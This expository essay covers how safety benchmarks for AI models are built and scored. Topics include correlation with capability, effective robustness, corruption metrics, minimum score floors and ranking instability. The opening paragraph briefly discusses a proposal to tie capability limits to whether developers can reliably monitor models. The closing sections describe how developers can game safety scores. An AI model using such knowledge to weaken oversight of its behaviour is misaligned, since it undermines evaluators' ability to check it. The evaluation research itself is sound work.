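Under OpenAI's proposal, a model's perplexity would determine when developers must prove that their safeguards work. OpenAI wants the first perplexity limit to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Pachocki has called on developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each limit should require. OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity figures, but developers have not yet agreed on how good the monitoring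 must be.

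## How can a test suite keep properties that do not track capability?

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark publish its capabilities correlation. This is probably the easiest way to protect a property that capability scores don't measure, because anyone who later shortens the suite can see which tests a capability test can't replace. Evaluators can also change how they score properties, combine results, and choose tests.

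### Publishing the correlation

A benchmark's builders should publish its correlation with capability, the list of models, the capability tests they used, and how closely the benchmark's results agree when it is repeated. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low correlation means that the property is independent of capability or that the measurement is noisy. Ren and colleagues want evaluators to recalculate the correlation as new training methods come into use.

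A reliable test whose scores correlate only weakly with capability can still be a poor measure of a safety property. Its builders could lower the correlation by deleting the questions that capable models tend to get right, without measuring the property any better.

Ren and colleagues prefer safety tests that don't correlate with capability. If that preference became a requirement for including a test, developers might drop tests of properties that improve with capability but still matter to users, such as avoiding popular misconceptions. It is safer to report each test's correlation with capability without using it to decide which tests to include.

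Researchers have taken up the method to some extent. In 2026, Desai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each compared safety tests with capability tests, but they were checking other people's benchmarks. Their work doesn't show that benchmark builders now publish the correlation.

### Scoring the difference from the usual trend

When a safety score does rise with capability, evaluators can still measure the part that capability doesn't explain. Image recognition researchers have done this for years with a measure called effective robustness. They use it to study how well models handle distribution shift, where the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

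Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models usually did better on shifted images too, so a high score there didn't show that a model was unusually robust. To separate the two, they took ordinary models with no special robustness training and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy $x$ on the standard test:

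$$\beta(x) = \sigma(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to a percentage. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the shifted test minus the prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

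Suppose models with 80% accuracy on the standard test usually reach 60% on shifted images. If one of them reaches 66%, its effective robustness is +6 points. With $w = 1$ and $b = -0.98$, the same line predicts 77% accuracy on shifted images for a model with 90% standard accuracy. If that model reaches only 76%, its effective robustness is −1 point, although it makes fewer mistakes on the shifted images than the model that reached 66%.

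Effective robustness therefore can't show which model a user should choose. Taori and colleagues added a measure called relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data when developers apply a robustness technique to a model. One measure can be positive while the other is negative. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist small, calculated changes to an image had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 models, a common design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful technique should improve both measures.

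Most techniques in the study provided little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of images, which helped only slightly. On ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's original procedure with new photographs, this training reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best.

The method works only if ordinary models follow a clear trend. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found close linear trends on many pairs of tests, whatever the model's design, size or length of training. Camelyon17, a test of finding tumours in tissue slides, was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. In a case like this, evaluators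 should just report the score for the new hospital.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data.

Evaluators could apply the same calculation to language models, for example by predicting a model's TruthfulQA score from its general capability score. A score far below the prediction would identify a model that repeats misconceptions more than its capability would suggest. But Ren and colleagues' data cover only 26 chat models, so a line fitted to them would be much less certain than one fitted to hundreds of image models.

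### How the control test changes the answer

The result also depends on which capability test evaluators use as the control. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the control was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on a YFCC test.

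A model tends to do worse on a control test that doesn't resemble its training data. The line then predicts too low a score on shifted images, which overstates the model's effective robustness. Shi and colleagues solved this by using both control tests to make each prediction. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero.

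This correction requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which the developers of leading language models seldom publish in detail. A single line also may not fit models with very different training data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports no readily apparent linear trend across models trained on a wide range of datasets. Evaluators who calculate a safety score this way should at least try several capability scores as controls. If a model's advantage disappears when the control changes, that advantage is weak evidence of better safety.

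### What happened to the corruption metrics

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep controlling for capability once a safety metric becomes popular. Their example is research on corruption robustness, which is how well image classifiers work on pictures degraded by fog, blur and similar effects.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They proposed two ways to score the results, both using AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, for comparison. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let $A_{s,c}$ be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

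$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s A_{s,c}}$$

The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_s (A_{s,c} - A_{\text{clean}})}$$

Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. Both are percentages, AlexNet scores 100 on each, and lower is better.

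AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, and the newer ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9%. Suppose fog raises these errors to 77% and 59%. ResNet-50's corruption error is its error divided by AlexNet's, 59/77, or about 77%. Its relative corruption error is the rise in its error divided by the rise in AlexNet's, 35.1/33.5, or about 105%. The published averages for ResNet-50 are almost the same, at 76.7% and 105.0%. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images because it was better at recognising images in general, although the damage raised its error slightly more.

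Later papers differed in which of the two metrics they used. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) uses mCE to measure robustness to corruption, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) summarises its results with average error and mCE. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) also reports relative mCE, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) still lists both as basic metrics. Four papers are too few to show how common each choice was, but they suggest that relative mCE, the controlled metric, became optional but did not disappear.

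Ren and colleagues support their claim of a drift by citing the paper that introduced CLIP, an image model trained on captions. This is a poor example because that paper did control for capability. According to Shi and colleagues, it reported effective robustness with ImageNet accuracy as the control, although this control test may have made CLIP look more robust than it was. Some researchers had replaced one controlled metric with another, which is also fairly good evidence that such a metric can change what researchers report.

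Preferring mCE is also sensible, because a user driving in fog cares how often the system is wrong in fog, not how much worse it is than on a clear day. The relative metric can also favour a bad model. A model that got 60% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones wrong would have a relative corruption error of about 60%, far better than AlexNet's, even though AlexNet would make fewer mistakes on both. Publishing both metrics avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work.

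### Minimum requirements instead of averages

Even a well-measured safety property can have little influence on a suite's overall score if evaluators average it with many capability tests. Suppose a suite has nine capability tests and one safety test. Model A scores 90 on each capability test and 40 on safety, for an average of 85. Model B scores 80 on each capability test and 70 on safety, for an average of 79, so A ranks higher despite its lower safety score.

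The evaluators could give safety more weight. If its weight is $v$ and the capability tests share the rest, B wins when

$$80(1-v) + 70v > 90(1-v) + 40v$$

which means $v > 0.25$. Safety would need more than a quarter of the total weight instead of a tenth. Even then, a model with higher capability scores could make up for the same poor safety result. A minimum requirement, or floor, prevents this. With a safety floor of 60, A is out however well it does elsewhere, and the evaluators rank the remaining models by their averages.

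Some benchmarks apply a similar idea to groups within a single test. In FMoW-WILDS, one of the tests that Miller and colleagues used, models classify satellite images and are scored by their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. A model with 80% accuracy in four regions and 40% in a fifth scores 40%, not its 72% average. Yet across 162 models, this worst-region score closely followed accuracy on familiar data ($R^2 = 0.984$). Scoring by the worst result stops a developer from offsetting a failure in one region with success in another, but it doesn't necessarily make the test independent of capability.

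The main statistical problem with a floor is that a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model passes. A model that would answer 62% of all possible safety questions correctly has about a 30% chance of falling below a floor of 60% on a test of 100 questions. With 1,000 questions, the chance is about 9%. Wrongful failures become more common when a model must clear several floors. If a sound model has a 10% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it will pass all ten only about 35% of the time.

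Developers also gain nothing from improving a property once their model scores safely above the floor for that property. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the score as well as whether the model passed.

### Who should set the floor?

Developers know their models best, but they lose money when a floor delays a release. The EU's Code of Practice makes them choose their risk limits in advance. This matters because a floor offers little protection if the developer can lower it after seeing the results.

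Customers can set their own minimum standards. A hospital might demand far better calibration than a games company, without the two having to agree. But customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to outsiders. Someone hurt in an attack that a chatbot helped to plan had no say in which model the attacker used. This is the best argument for letting a government or other public body set minimum standards for the most serious misuse, even if developers and customers set the rest.

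Whoever sets the floor should base it on how much harm they will accept, not on the scores of existing models. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a regulator will accept one dangerous answer per million requests. The model may then answer at most 1% of dangerous requests, so the floor for refusals is 99%. A floor of 60% would allow 40 dangerous answers per million requests. Since a model that refused everything would meet either floor, the regulator would also need to set a minimum for answering harmless requests.

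### Choosing criteria before looking at scores

Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to choosing tests by starting with a use and a possible harm, deciding which property would prevent that harm, and only then looking for a test. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the harm might be that a patient acts on a confident but wrong answer. The property to test is then calibration or abstention, whether or not current models differ on it or improve with scale. If the evaluators publish this decision before they run any models, they can't quietly drop the property when the scores are flat or embarrassing.

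They still have to show that the test measures the property. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. In the medical example, evaluators would ask these questions:

- Do the test questions cover the range of things patients ask?
- Do the scores agree with other tests of calibration?
- Are they distinct from scores on tests of medical knowledge?
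- Do they predict how often patients are misled in practice?

Giving the same score on every run is not enough, because a test can be perfectly repeatable and still miss most of the property.

Many benchmark builders don't start this way. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles after screening 46,114 from six major venues. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the benchmarks in that review relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using material that is easy to obtain. This habit alone could leave out important harms, because records of patients misled by chatbots are harder to obtain than exam questions.

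A checklist can help with the practical side. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices for designing, implementing, documenting and maintaining a benchmark. The list draws on published work and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. For example, builders should define the concept they are testing, explain how it translates into a task, involve subject experts, and say how people should and shouldn't interpret the score.

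*BetterBench* used the checklist to score 24 benchmarks, giving each practice 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. Fourteen had no repeated runs of the same model and no estimate of uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the original results. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0, but developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

The team admits that builders could game the checklist by adopting only the easiest practices, since all 46 count equally. They also did not assess construct validity, which would have required experts in each subject. A benchmark can therefore score highly without covering the property a user cares about.

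Evaluators can only start from a stated harm if someone has foreseen it. OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and a written list of harms might have led the company to test for it. A list would help less with a new kind of failure, so evaluators also need open-ended testing and user reports.

### The cost of variety

A suite that covers many different properties is harder to summarise in one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a suite to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some suites average the task scores. Others, including HELM, use only rankings and count how often each model beats another.

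Arrow's theorem, a famous result about voting, applies to suites that use only rankings. With at least three tasks and three models, no such suite can do all of the following:

- produce a ranking whatever order the tasks put the models in
- rank one model above another whenever every task does
- avoid letting a single task decide everything
- rank any two models using only how the tasks rank those two

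HELM's method violates the last condition, so adding a third model can change the order of the other two. In Zhang and Hardt's example, four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3. Three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Across all pairwise comparisons on the nine tasks, models 1 and 2 each win 10 times and tie for first place. When a fourth model is added, it beats model 1 on three tasks and never beats model 2, so model 1 now has 16 wins and model 2 has 19. (Zhang and Hardt's figures imply 17 for model 1, but their rankings give 16.) Model 2 takes the lead even though the order of the original three models is unchanged on every task.

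In suites that average scores, the overall winner can also change when no test's ranking does. If some of a task's correct answers are replaced with random ones, the task should still rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. In the earlier example, A leads B by 10 points on each of nine capability tests and trails by 30 on safety. If only a share $\alpha$ of the capability answers remains intact, A's total lead on those tests falls from 90 points to $90\alpha$, so B wins overall once $\alpha$ is below one third.

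Zhang and Hardt scored the disagreement between tasks, meaning how much the models' ranking differed from task to task, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used a computer search to find the changes that disrupted the final ranking most. Suites with more disagreement were generally less stable. SuperGLUE had a disagreement score of 0.13, and the changes could move a model by up to 33% of the length of the ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the figures were 0.82 and 86%, or about 85 places among the 100 models they examined. Across the suites that average scores, the correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 by one measure and 0.77 by another. Across those that use rankings, it was 0.61 and 0.50.

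These results describe bad cases rather than typical ones. For suites that average scores, the search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which almost removes the task from the average. If a suite's tests measure different things, nearly removing one should change the ranking. Some of the disagreement on the Open LLM Leaderboard may also come from poor-quality models, since the leaderboard had few restrictions on entry.

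Running ten copies of one reasoning test would produce a very stable ranking but would not measure safety. Evaluators who want a suite to cover varied properties would do better to publish a separate score for each property and show how the overall ranking changes under different reasonable weights. Setting a fixed minimum score also helps, because adding another model to the comparison can't change whether the existing ones pass.

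### When the property becomes a target

Once a neglected property has its own score, developers have a reason to raise that score by any means available. If the test suite sets a minimum score, they can keep testing new versions until one passes. A model that would get 55% of all possible safety questions right has about an 18% chance of reaching a 60% minimum on a test of 100 questions. A developer who tests five equally weak versions, with new questions each time, has a better than 60% chance that at least one will pass. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by testing the chosen version again.

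A developer can also inflate effective robustness by lowering a model's score on the standard test. In the earlier example, a model with 80% on the standard test and 66% on the shifted test had an effective robustness of +6. If the developer lowered its standard accuracy to 75% without changing the shifted score, the shifted score predicted by the line would fall to 53%, and effective robustness would rise to +13. Publishing the scores on both tests makes this easier to notice.

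Researchers can improve a model's score on a test without achieving the test's purpose, even when nobody cheats. Taori and colleagues found several models with high effective robustness to artificial damage such as noise and blur but little or none on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Among models that had extra data or special robustness training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial damage, and −0.05 with resistance to small, calculated changes in an image.

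Hendrycks and Dietterich had tried to limit this problem. They discouraged researchers from training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, asked them to say so if they did, and supplied four other corruptions for development. These rules help keep the test corruptions out of training, but they can't guarantee that resistance to artificial fog will carry over to real photographs. Taori and colleagues had to test the models on unaltered images to find out whether it did.
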